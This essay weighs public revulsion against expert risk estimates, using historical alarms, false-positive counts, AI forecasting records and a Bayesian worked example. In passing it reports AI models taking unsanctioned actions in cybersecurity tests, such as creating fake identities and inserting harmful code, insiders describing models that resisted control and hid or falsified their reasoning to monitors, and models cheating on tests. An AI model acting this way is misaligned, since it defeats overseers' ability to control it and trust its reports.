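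The critics were right and most of the experts were wrong, which is why opponents of new technology like this example. But the critics were a minority among lay people too. A 1937 *Fortune* poll found that about two-thirds of Americans favoured sterilising "mental defectives", and many liberal Protestant ministers preached in favour of eugenics. A council that went by average opinion would have gone ahead. It would have done better to read the objections, since Wedgwood's point about the courts was specific and anyone could check it against the bill. He was also indignant on behalf of people who would lose their rights, which is the kind of emotion Roeser defends and has little to do with disgust.

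### Asbestos and leaded petrol

Asbestos is a mineral fibre that builders used for decades because it doesn't burn. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that its dust was harming workers. Government investigators confirmed the lung damage in 1930, and by the mid-1960s researchers had linked even fairly light exposure to cancer. Builders kept putting it into homes and schools, and Britain didn't ban the last type until 1999. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to asbestos exposure at work.

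Asbestos is not disgusting. It was hidden inside walls and protected people from fire, a danger they feared, and workers typically fell ill several decades after breathing it in. If Kelly is right that disgust evolved to respond to things like rotten meat, a clean grey board would not trigger it.

Leaded petrol caused a scare in October 1924, when five workers died, some hallucinating, after making the lead additive at a refinery in New Jersey. Newspapers called the petrol "loony gas", and New York City banned it. The manufacturers suspended sales while a committee of experts, appointed by the head of the US public health service, investigated. After comparing garage workers and drivers over a few months, the committee found no good grounds for prohibition, though it called for further studies. Sales resumed in 1926, and the public lost interest for about forty years. In 2022 the sociologist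 Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that childhood exposure to exhaust lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of between two and three each.

The committee had looked for lead poisoning severe enough to diagnose, but the main damage was a small loss in each of very many children. No parent could have seen it, so public vigilance would not have revealed it. Some AI systems could do harm in the same way. If a program gives slightly worse advice to millions of people, it may never produce a case that shocks anyone, and a board that takes the public's silence as a sign of safety will miss the harm.

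### Mad cow disease

Alarm did prove right about bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), the disease behind Midgley's example of the cattle feed. In 1989 a British expert committee judged the risk to people "remote", but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Officials tended to repeat only the reassurance. In 1990, schools took beef off the menu after a pet cat died of a similar illness, and John Gummer, the agriculture minister, responded by offering his four-year-old daughter a hamburger on camera.

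In March 1996 the British government admitted that eating infected beef had probably given people a fatal brain disease. The disease has killed 178 people in Britain. The official inquiry reported in 2000 that ministers had not lied, because they believed what they said, but that their "campaign of reassurance was a mistake."

The worried parents were right that the risk was real, but few of them could have said how big it was, and neither could the experts, even after 1996. In 2000, Azra Ghani and other epidemiologists calculated that the deaths so far were consistent with an eventual total of anywhere from 63 to 136,000. The actual total was close to the bottom of that range.

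### Nuclear power

Nuclear power appears twice in the table because people feared several things about it. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data estimates that it has caused about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including those from Chernobyl and Fukushima. Her estimate for coal is 24.6, mostly from air pollution, which is roughly 800 times as many deaths for the same amount of electricity.

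The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 killed about 30 people within months. United Nations agencies later expected up to 4,000 cancer deaths among the people most exposed, and some estimates for all of Europe are in the tens of thousands. The lay people who had told Slovic and colleagues they expected 100,000 or more deaths in a disastrous year were too pessimistic, probably by a wide margin.

But the same people were right that a reactor could fail badly enough to empty whole towns. Chernobyl eventually drove some 350,000 people from their homes. Experts' estimates were too imprecise to rule much out. According to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, the US government's Reactor Safety Study had put the chance of an accident like the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor per year, without counting human error.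 Waste is still a worry, since most countries with reactors have no permanent store for their used fuel.

Hansen and Tickner deny that fear alone stopped the building of American reactors. By September 1974, more than four years before Three Mile Island, power companies had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished plants, and 14 months later they had delayed 122. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast. They add that anyone judging the decision should count waste and cost as well as accidents. That is reasonable, but a full account should also include deaths from the smoke of the coal plants that ran instead.

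### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Individual cases like these can support almost any conclusion, so some researchers have tried counting them. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of cases in which governments had ignored early warnings. Its editors had asked industry for examples of the opposite mistake, needless precaution, and received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner searched for such examples for the second volume, published in 2013.

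They defined a *regulatory false positive* as a case that meets two conditions:

1. Regulators suspected that an activity posed a risk and took measures to reduce it.
2. Later evidence gives at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. On the scale they used, high confidence starts at 67%.

Bans, restrictions and compulsory labels count as measures, but a decision to study the risk further doesn't. The researchers collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false positive, drawing on books, articles, websites and interviews, then checked each against reviews by scientific bodies. The full list breaks down as follows.

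| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain, which damaged some mountain forests |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Avoiding one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
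| Genuine false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four they accepted were saccharin, food irradiation, swine flu and southern corn leaf blight, a disease of maize. The United States required a warning label on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists now think the mechanism doesn't operate in people.

The swine flu case began in 1976, when 12 soldiers at an army base in New Jersey caught a strain related to the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918. One soldier died. Experts advising President Ford voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine appeared to raise the risk of a rare nerve disease from less than one in a million to between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000.

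Scientists and officials raised the alarms about flu, saccharin and maize. Public unease mattered for food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill bacteria, because shoppers stayed reluctant to buy the food after reviewers had declared it safe. But even that alarm was not mainly lay revulsion. Regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 because animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving young. These cases are better evidence that experts sometimes raise false alarms than that the public does.

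Hansen and Tickner found four false positives in 88 cases and conclude that they are "few and far between" compared with failures to act. Much of that low rate comes from how they define a false positive. Only 32 of the cases have a clear verdict, 28 that the suspected danger was real and 4 that it wasn't, so one in eight of those was a false positive. The definition also leaves out the MMR vaccine scare, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Yet as a case of public fear, it was a clear false alarm. A 1998 study of 12 children suggested a link between the vaccine and autism, many British parents stopped vaccinating, and several large studies then found no link.

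Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false would raise the share of false alarms to 15 in 43, or about a third. That would be too many, because one of the 11 was about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. Still, the share depends heavily on how unregulated alarms are counted, which has nothing to do with how good the public's judgement is.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) replied to an earlier version of the count, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He argued that it called many uncertain risks "real" without any demonstrated harm. The count accepted fears about dioxin, for example, partly on the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil. The 2013 list seems open to the same complaint, since it classes the flavouring monosodium glutamate as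 a real risk although the US Food and Drug Administration regards it as generally safe. Some errors go the other way. The list includes BSE among the undecided cases, even though the human disease had killed more than 170 people in Britain by then.

The bigger difficulty is that a few critics of regulation supplied most of the 88 cases as examples of needless alarm. The count therefore shows how often those critics were right, not what share of all precautions were needless. Hansen and Tickner suggest that some of the false claims of needless alarm came from industries that recruited scientists to cast doubt on real dangers.

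A rival count shows how much the result depends on who picks the cases. PJ Media's *Past Alarmism and the Future of Manmade Global Warming* (2011) reports that the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong examined 26 alarms they considered similar to the one about global warming, and found all 26 false or so exaggerated that the remedy did more harm than the problem. A random sample of alarms would be unlikely to produce that result, and Green and Armstrong were looking for parallels to a warning they already rejected.

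### Thirty-one health warnings

Allan Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004) uses a better sample, because Mazur, a sociologist, took his cases from a collection that someone else had made for another purpose. In 1977 Edward Lawless published more than forty case studies of public alarm over technology, chosen to represent the worries then in the news. Mazur kept the 31 that concerned human health, which date from 1948 to 1971. They include thalidomide, the contraceptive pill, fluoride in drinking water, DDT, asbestos and injuries on artificial turf.

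He then asked whether each warning looked true with several decades of hindsight, relying mostly on bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences. Where the evidence was still unclear, he went by what regulators did. For instance, nobody had shown that low doses of X-rays do harm, but he treated the warning about them as valid because regulators want people to avoid needless exposure.

Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review by the journalist J. W. Anderson, reports that 18 of the warnings were true by this standard and 13 were false, a success rate of 58%. If the 31 were a random sample of the period's health warnings, the rate for all of them could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. This rate doesn't measure how many dangers went unnoticed, because Lawless collected only "social shocks" and left out hazards that shocked nobody.

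Mazur asked whether people could have told the true warnings from the false ones at the time. He tested four ideas: that true warnings come from reputable scientists doing ordinary research, and that false ones come from people with a grudge against the producer, attract hyped coverage, or involve an issue that is already popular. For example, scientists with nothing against shoe shops warned about the X-ray machines that the shops once used to check the fit of customers' shoes. The alarm over fluoride began with political activists in Wisconsin who called it "rat poison".

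The source of a warning was the clearest sign of whether it would prove true. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing their normal work at a recognised institution proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizens' groups. Warnings that appeared on their own were also more likely to be true than those that came during other health scares, but hype made no difference.

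The finding about sources is a little circular. Mazur relied on established scientific bodies to decide which warnings were true, and those bodies are likely to agree with warnings from established scientists. If a citizens' group was right about something scientists never properly studied, Mazur would have counted its warning as false. There are also important exceptions, such as Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* made DDT notorious. She had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist, and her warning came soon after a false scare about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide. It therefore lacked both of the signs that helped to identify true warnings.

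### From health warnings to moral revulsion

Neither count measures how reliable moral revulsion is. Saccharin and artificial turf didn't horrify people, and a toxicologist who reports tumours in rats isn't expressing a moral intuition. To measure its reliability, somebody would have to list new technologies without regard to their fame, use old surveys or letters to find out which ones people considered repellent at the time, and check what happened to each. Nobody seems to have done this.

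Even that study could test only objections about harm, because medical records can't show whether discarding embryos was wrong. Nearly everyone now agrees that the critics of eugenics were right, but people came to agree partly because they changed their minds about rights and equality, not only because they learned more about heredity. Later agreement is some evidence on a moral question, though a community can also gradually come to accept something bad.

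A board can still draw a few tentative lessons from this history. The best supported comes from Mazur's study of 31 cases in one country. It suggests that a complaint about a patient-sorting system is more likely to hold up if it starts with a teaching hospital's study of the system's errors than if it starts with a campaign. Mazur's finding about hype suggests that complaints that go viral are no less likely to be true than others. That is some reason to doubt Caplan's advice to discount disgust that other people encourage, although Mazur was studying warnings about health.

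An alarm may also be more likely to prove right if people have already been hurt. Asbestos workers were ill and refinery workers had died when the first warnings came, while opponents of IVF and GM food were mostly predicting harm. This pattern comes from a few famous cases, and exceptions are easy to find. A soldier had died of swine flu before that false alarm, and the scientists who warned about X-rays in shoe shops were reasoning mainly from the known effects of radiation.

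Being specific probably helps too, if only because a specific fear is quicker to test. The claim that the children would have birth defects was false, but doctors could check it, and the fear faded once they had. If a resident says that the sorting program will overlook patients who can't describe their pain, the hospital can test that before the program goes live.

A council could also start keeping the record that historians lack. Before each new system goes into use, including routine ones that nobody has complained about, the council could ask a sample of residents how they feel about it, then check two years later what harm it did. After thirty or forty systems, the council would have its own figures for how often harm followed, both when residents were alarmed and when they weren't.

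## How far to trust expert assessments of AI risk

A council that starts keeping this record will wait years before the record is very useful. Until then, the council will depend on what specialists say about each new system. Specialists arrive at their figures in several ways, some much more reliable than others.

### Five ways to estimate a risk

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where judgement enters |
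|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of models | Tasks that testers set for the system | Scores and lists of failures | Choosing the tasks and deciding which score is worrying |
| Incident data | Reports of things that went wrong | Counts and descriptions | Deciding what counts as an incident and guessing how many went unreported |
| Expert surveys | Answers from many researchers | Percentages and averages | Choosing whom to ask and how to word the question |
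| Forecasting panels | Probabilities or dates from selected forecasters | A median and a spread | Turning a vague worry into a question with a checkable answer |
| Structured elicitation | Experts' estimates for each step towards a harm | A range for the expected harm | Choosing the steps and supplying most of the numbers |

AI companies rely heavily on tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking. A company typically names a level of ability in advance and promises extra safeguards if a model reaches it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) objects that these tests measure ability rather than risk. The harm from a model that can hack also depends on how many criminals use it, how well their targets defend themselves and what a successful attack costs. A company that looks only at test scores can't tell how much its safeguards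 reduce the risk.

Incident data has a different weakness, which is that a count of incidents doesn't measure how often they happen. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In some cases, a model tried to set up fake online identities or slip harmful code into open-source software. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These incidents show that such behaviour happens, but without the number of test runs for each model, nobody can tell whether Mythos 5 misbehaves more often or the institute simply tested it more.

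Structured elicitation is meant to improve experts' estimates by controlling how they confer. The best-known version is the Delphi method, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes as repeated rounds of estimates with anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Murray and colleagues used a variant described in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each expert first studies the material alone and writes down an estimate with reasons. The group then discusses where the estimates differ, and each expert makes a second estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates without requiring the experts to agree.

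The experts estimated four quantities, which multiply to give the expected damage:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

As an invented example, suppose that 100 criminal groups each try 10 attacks a year, that 2% of attacks succeed, and that each success causes $500,000 in damage. The expected damage is 100 × 10 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups and the damage per success by 20% each, and the attempts per group and the success rate by 50% each, the expected damage more than triples, to $32.4 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so an expert who overestimates every factor by 50% will put the damage at about five times its true value.

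Since the experts give ranges, a computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. This technique, *Monte Carlo simulation*, produces a spread of possible results.

Nine cybersecurity experts took part in the study by Murray and colleagues, but they assessed only one of its nine kinds of attack. For the rest, the team used language models in place of experts and asked one human expert to look for implausible values. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more when they had to imagine a more capable AI. The language models gave more confident estimates and tended to predict less added risk. In seven of the nine cases, the results suggest that the AI of the time already increased the danger. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their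 exact numbers yet. They published the numbers so that experts could see exactly where they disagree, which is hard when one expert calls a risk "high" and another calls it "moderate".

### A product's failure rate and an event without precedent

A hospital can test a patient-sorting program on last year's records and count how often it would have ranked a seriously ill patient too low. If the hospital finds no such mistakes in 3,000 cases, it can use a statistical rule of thumb called the *rule of three* to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3 in 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. That limit is useful, but the program could still make up to 100 dangerous mistakes a year in a department that sees 100,000 patients. The limit holds only if next year's patients resemble last year's and the vendor doesn't change the program.

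Nobody has records of AI systems escaping human control and killing millions of people, so experts can't calculate the chance of it from past cases. A specialist who puts that chance at 5% this century is reporting how convincing she finds certain arguments, and a colleague who says 0.1% may know all the same facts. Her 5% can be mistaken for a measured rate, such as a hospital's error rate, because both are written as percentages.

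Regular feedback matters as much for estimates of probability as for the intuitions that Klein and Kahneman studied. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) gives American weather forecasters as its best example. They soon see whether it rained, and they are well *calibrated*, meaning that it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain.

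Life insurance underwriters have a harder time learning from outcomes, because a customer may die 20 years into a 25-year policy. Their trainers judge them by how closely they agree with senior colleagues. In one experiment, underwriters were no better than students at directly estimating how often various events kill people, and both groups guessed too high. The underwriters were better at estimating how many times more deaths one cause produces than another. People who forecast AI catastrophes get even less feedback, so they can easily mistake agreement among themselves for accuracy.

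Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risk more accurately than other people. Most of the studies had compared the two groups' answers without checking either against the facts. Wright and colleagues trace the common belief in expert accuracy largely to a study in which 15 risk assessors' ratings of 30 hazards closely followed annual deaths. That study is weak evidence of greater accuracy, because the lay groups meant more by "risk" than deaths, and the 15 assessors are very unlikely to have all been experts on hazards as varied as nuclear power, mountain climbing and spray cans.

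Experts may be more accurate than other people even though there is little evidence that they are. But a board shouldn't take their accuracy for granted, especially about events that rarely or never happen. It has much more reason to believe someone about the hospital's program if that person has spent a month testing it.

### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Some predictions about AI can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were specialists, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Four of the questions with known answers were about AI. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

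| Result that AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One unlikely event doesn't prove a forecast wrong, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. But all four surprises were in the same direction. They probably aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve would have got all four wrong.

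Across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters still did not beat two very simple assumptions, that nothing will change and that the present trend will continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, which is a reason to ask several experts instead of one.

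The institute now questions a standing group of 339 experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. A board that consults a single expert therefore hears only about half of the uncertainty, even if she is frank about her doubts.

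In August and September 2025 the panel considered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased Claude model to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped to produce hundreds of other proofs. The 10% forecast is a less clear miss than it looks, because some forecasters had allowed for the two-year wait before anyone can collect the prize.

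The panel's forecasts from spring 2026 became outdated even faster. The research group METR measures AI by how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks it can complete. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. Experts expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

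These figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, which also covers *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The demanding definition of AGI requires a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Rapid progress in mathematics and hacking during 2026 doesn't show that 2050 is wrong for such a system, but the record so far suggests that the panel's dates are more likely too late than too early.

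Not everyone was too cautious. Epoch AI, a research group, helped to analyse predictions for 2025 by 421 people, most of whom had joined through an AI newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were worse at predicting real-world effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion.

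Forecasts can also be misreported. Murphy and colleagues first wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute later corrected the wording. That share is not the probability of rapid progress, since an expert who predicted 23% could be certain that most of the panel would choose another description.

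### Why faster progress doesn't settle the risk

Experts who underestimated AI also underestimated some of its dangers, but not necessarily all of them. Epoch AI's forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. The forecasters had not expected AI to give beginners so much useful help.

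But a more capable system can also be safer. If patient-sorting programs improve faster than expected, they will put fewer sick people in the wrong queue, so an older estimate of that risk will be too high. The same progress may make it easier for criminals to break into the hospital's network, so the older estimate of that risk will be too low unless the hospital uses AI to fix the weak points first. The hospital's board therefore has to revise its estimate for each harm separately.

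The same caution applies to the largest risks. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave much lower estimates of catastrophe than the experts did, a gap that 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* discusses. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. That error counts against superforecasters who thought the danger was small because progress would be slow, but it gives much less reason to change their minds to those who thought people would notice trouble and respond in time. Across all participants, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk.

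### Interests, enthusiasts and uncounted harms

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to convince investors that their businesses were sound and growing fast, while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. According to Fortune (2026), a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

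Interests can also lead people to overstate a risk. A charity that raises money to prevent AI disasters has a reason to find them likely, and a company that calls its own model dangerously powerful is also advertising it. It helps to ask what someone stands to lose by making a statement. An employee who says that her company's best model is too dangerous to sell risks her job and perhaps the value of her shares, so her warning deserves more weight than the same words from a competitor.

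People who expect little good from AI rarely choose to work on it. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) and found that 87% thought the benefits of AI equaled or outweighed the risks. Fewer than 1% thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives. Researchers at companies were more likely than those at universities to say that the public worries too much. Only about 5% of the people invited completed the survey, so the respondents had chosen both to enter the field and to answer.

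Self-selection can also favour pessimists. Three-quarters of the forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than humans at every task would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. An organiser can get an optimistic or pessimistic panel depending on where they recruit.

O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise surveys such as one from 2023, in which an organisation concerned with existential risk asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. They say that such questions treat researchers as if knowing about AI let them predict society's future, and that a single probability hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation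 (8.8%). Only 3.4% named existential risk.

This is weaker evidence against talk of catastrophe than they suggest, because a researcher can believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry most about fake news. Another 4% of answers were about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, a closely related concern. The survey also dates from the summer of 2024, well before the incidents that alarmed the laboratories in 2026. Their complaint about false precision is stronger, particularly when a newspaper prints the average probability without the spread.

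Assessments can also mislead by what they leave out. Murray and colleagues express cyber risk as economic damage per year, which includes the financial losses from a leak of psychiatric records but not the patients' shame. Every risk model has to choose what to measure, so this omission is no sign of bad faith. The answers that O'Donovan and colleagues collected fall into about fifty categories, from deskilling to bias, and a board could use these as a checklist for finding what an assessment omits.

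### How much evidence is enough

Even a specialist with nothing to gain must decide when the evidence is strong enough to call a system safe. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't make this kind of decision without value judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts a hypothesis has judged the evidence to be strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

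A small calculation shows how this works. Let *p* be the probability that a system is dangerous, *B* the benefit of releasing it if it is safe, and *L* the loss from releasing it if it is dangerous. Release pays on average when

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*, which is the same as *p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If the loss would be 9 times the benefit, releasing the system is worthwhile only when the probability of the loss, *p*, is below 10%. If the loss would be 99 times the benefit, *p* has to be below 1%. Two specialists who agree that *p* is 5% can therefore disagree about whether the system is safe enough, and more testing may not resolve their disagreement.

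The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis, without accepting or rejecting it, and let other people decide what to do. This is good advice for anyone who reports to a hospital board, but it doesn't remove all values from the science. In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas discussed a study of rats exposed to dioxin, in which pathologists disagreed about which liver slides showed cancer. A pathologist who counts every doubtful slide as cancer will miss few dangers but raise more false alarms, and any probability she then reports will depend on that choice. AI testers face the same difficulty when they have to classify a model's odd behavior as deception or misunderstanding. Douglas thought that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but can't replace evidence.

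OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to set different standards in August 2026. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The companies may have had different evidence, since the models were different. But a company that stops because it can't rule out a danger is requiring evidence of safety before it proceeds, while one that continues because it trusts its safeguards accepts some risk that they will fail. By September, OpenAI had decided that Astra had reached its "critical" level for cybersecurity but still planned a broad release, with the strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers.

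### What specialists still know better

Despite these doubts, a specialist's guess is still better than a layperson's, because specialists know how AI systems fail. For example, developers often train a model by rewarding it for passing tests, and a capable model may learn to cheat. A nurse who sees an excellent test score has no particular reason to suspect this, but a specialist does, and can design a test that is harder to cheat on. The educated public also did poorly in the 2022 tournament, which suggests that forecasting skill or subject knowledge helps, at least with questions that resolve within a few years.

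A conflict of interest is a reason to check a claim, though a vendor's accuracy figures may still be true. Outsiders can do some of the checking, as the UK institute did when it recorded the 19 unsanctioned actions. Experts can also correct one another. In an earlier study of the Delphi method, Rowe and Wright found that the more accurate members of a group changed their estimates less between rounds than the others, which should pull the group towards better answers.

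But outsiders can check only what they can see. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic used "heavily" for its own coding and research but did not plan to release. The public learned about it from the company's risk report. A hospital is better placed than the public, because it can refuse to buy a program until an independent tester has checked it.

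### Experts against experts

In November 2026, two well-informed groups were worried about quite different things, although people often talk as if "the experts" stood on one side and a nervous public on the other.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and eventually to transform society. But they think its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. A forecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* makes a similar point about self-driving cars, comparing AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a growing gap between AI's fast progress on tasks with easily checked answers and its progress on open-ended work. When they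 had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected them.

Two weeks later Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing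 so hurt the company.

Two dozen sources can establish that the worry exists, but they can't show what share of the staff feels it, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. Their evidence is also partly compatible with Kapoor and colleagues' view, because a model can be hard to control in a laboratory this year even if hospitals take ten years to reorganise around AI. The two groups disagree mainly about what to do. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available and want society to become more resilient, whereas some of the insiders would keep the models from the public or never build them.

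A hospital board can judge a patient-sorting program without settling that argument. If the vendor promises it will transform the emergency department within a year, Kapoor and colleagues give the board good reason to doubt it. The employees' warnings matter more if the vendor plans to replace a narrow program with a general-purpose model that can act on the hospital's network by itself.

### Questions for any assessment

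A board can put the same questions to a vendor's safety report, a regulator's review or a professor's forecast:

1. Did the assessors test this version of the system, on people like those it will serve? A trial in a city teaching hospital says little about a rural clinic where half the patients arrive by helicopter.
2. How many cases did they examine, and what is the highest failure rate that would fit the result?
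3. If the figure is a forecast, has the forecaster made similar ones that somebody has scored? If not, the reasons deserve more attention than the number.
4. Which harms did they leave out, and who would suffer them?
5. How sure did they have to be before they called the system safe, and who chose that standard?
6. Who paid for the work, who could have stopped its publication, and has anyone without a stake repeated it?
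7. On which points would another competent specialist disagree? An assessor who can't think of any probably hasn't asked one.
8. What result would make them withdraw their approval, and who will be looking for it once the system is running?

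## Calculating how much revulsion should change a decision

A hypothetical case shows how to combine a specialist estimate and public revulsion in one calculation. A school district is considering cameras that read pupils' faces and alert the teacher when a child seems bored, confused or upset. Specialists estimate a 5% chance that the software would seriously harm pupils by regularly misreading them and getting them punished or sent for treatment they don't need. Most parents are revolted when they hear about the plan.

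### Updating the 5%

*Bayes' rule* is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with *odds*, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A 5% chance is the same as odds of 5 to 95, or 1/19. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the reaction = odds before the reaction × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the parents' reaction is if the cameras are harmful than if they are harmless. Doctors use the same kind of ratio to revise a diagnosis after a test result, as *Diagnostic tests performance indices* explains. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, a test with a ratio of 1 has no diagnostic value because healthy people are as likely to test positive as sick ones.

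The table applies the rule to three invented pairs of reaction rates.

| Chance of revulsion if the cameras are harmful | Chance of revulsion if they are harmless | Likelihood ratio | Chance of serious harm after the reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 1.2 | about 6% |
| 80% | 40% | 2 | about 9.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 5 | about 21% |

Counting cases gives the same answers. Out of 1,000 districts like this one, the cameras would do serious harm in 50. With the rates in the middle row, parents would be revolted in 40 of those 50 districts and in 380 of the other 950. That makes 420 districts with revolted parents, and the cameras would do serious harm in 40 of them, or 9.5%.

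Whether 9.5% is too high depends on how large the harm would be compared with the benefit. If serious harm would be nine times as bad as harmless cameras would be good, the formula for releasing a risky system sets the limit at 10%.

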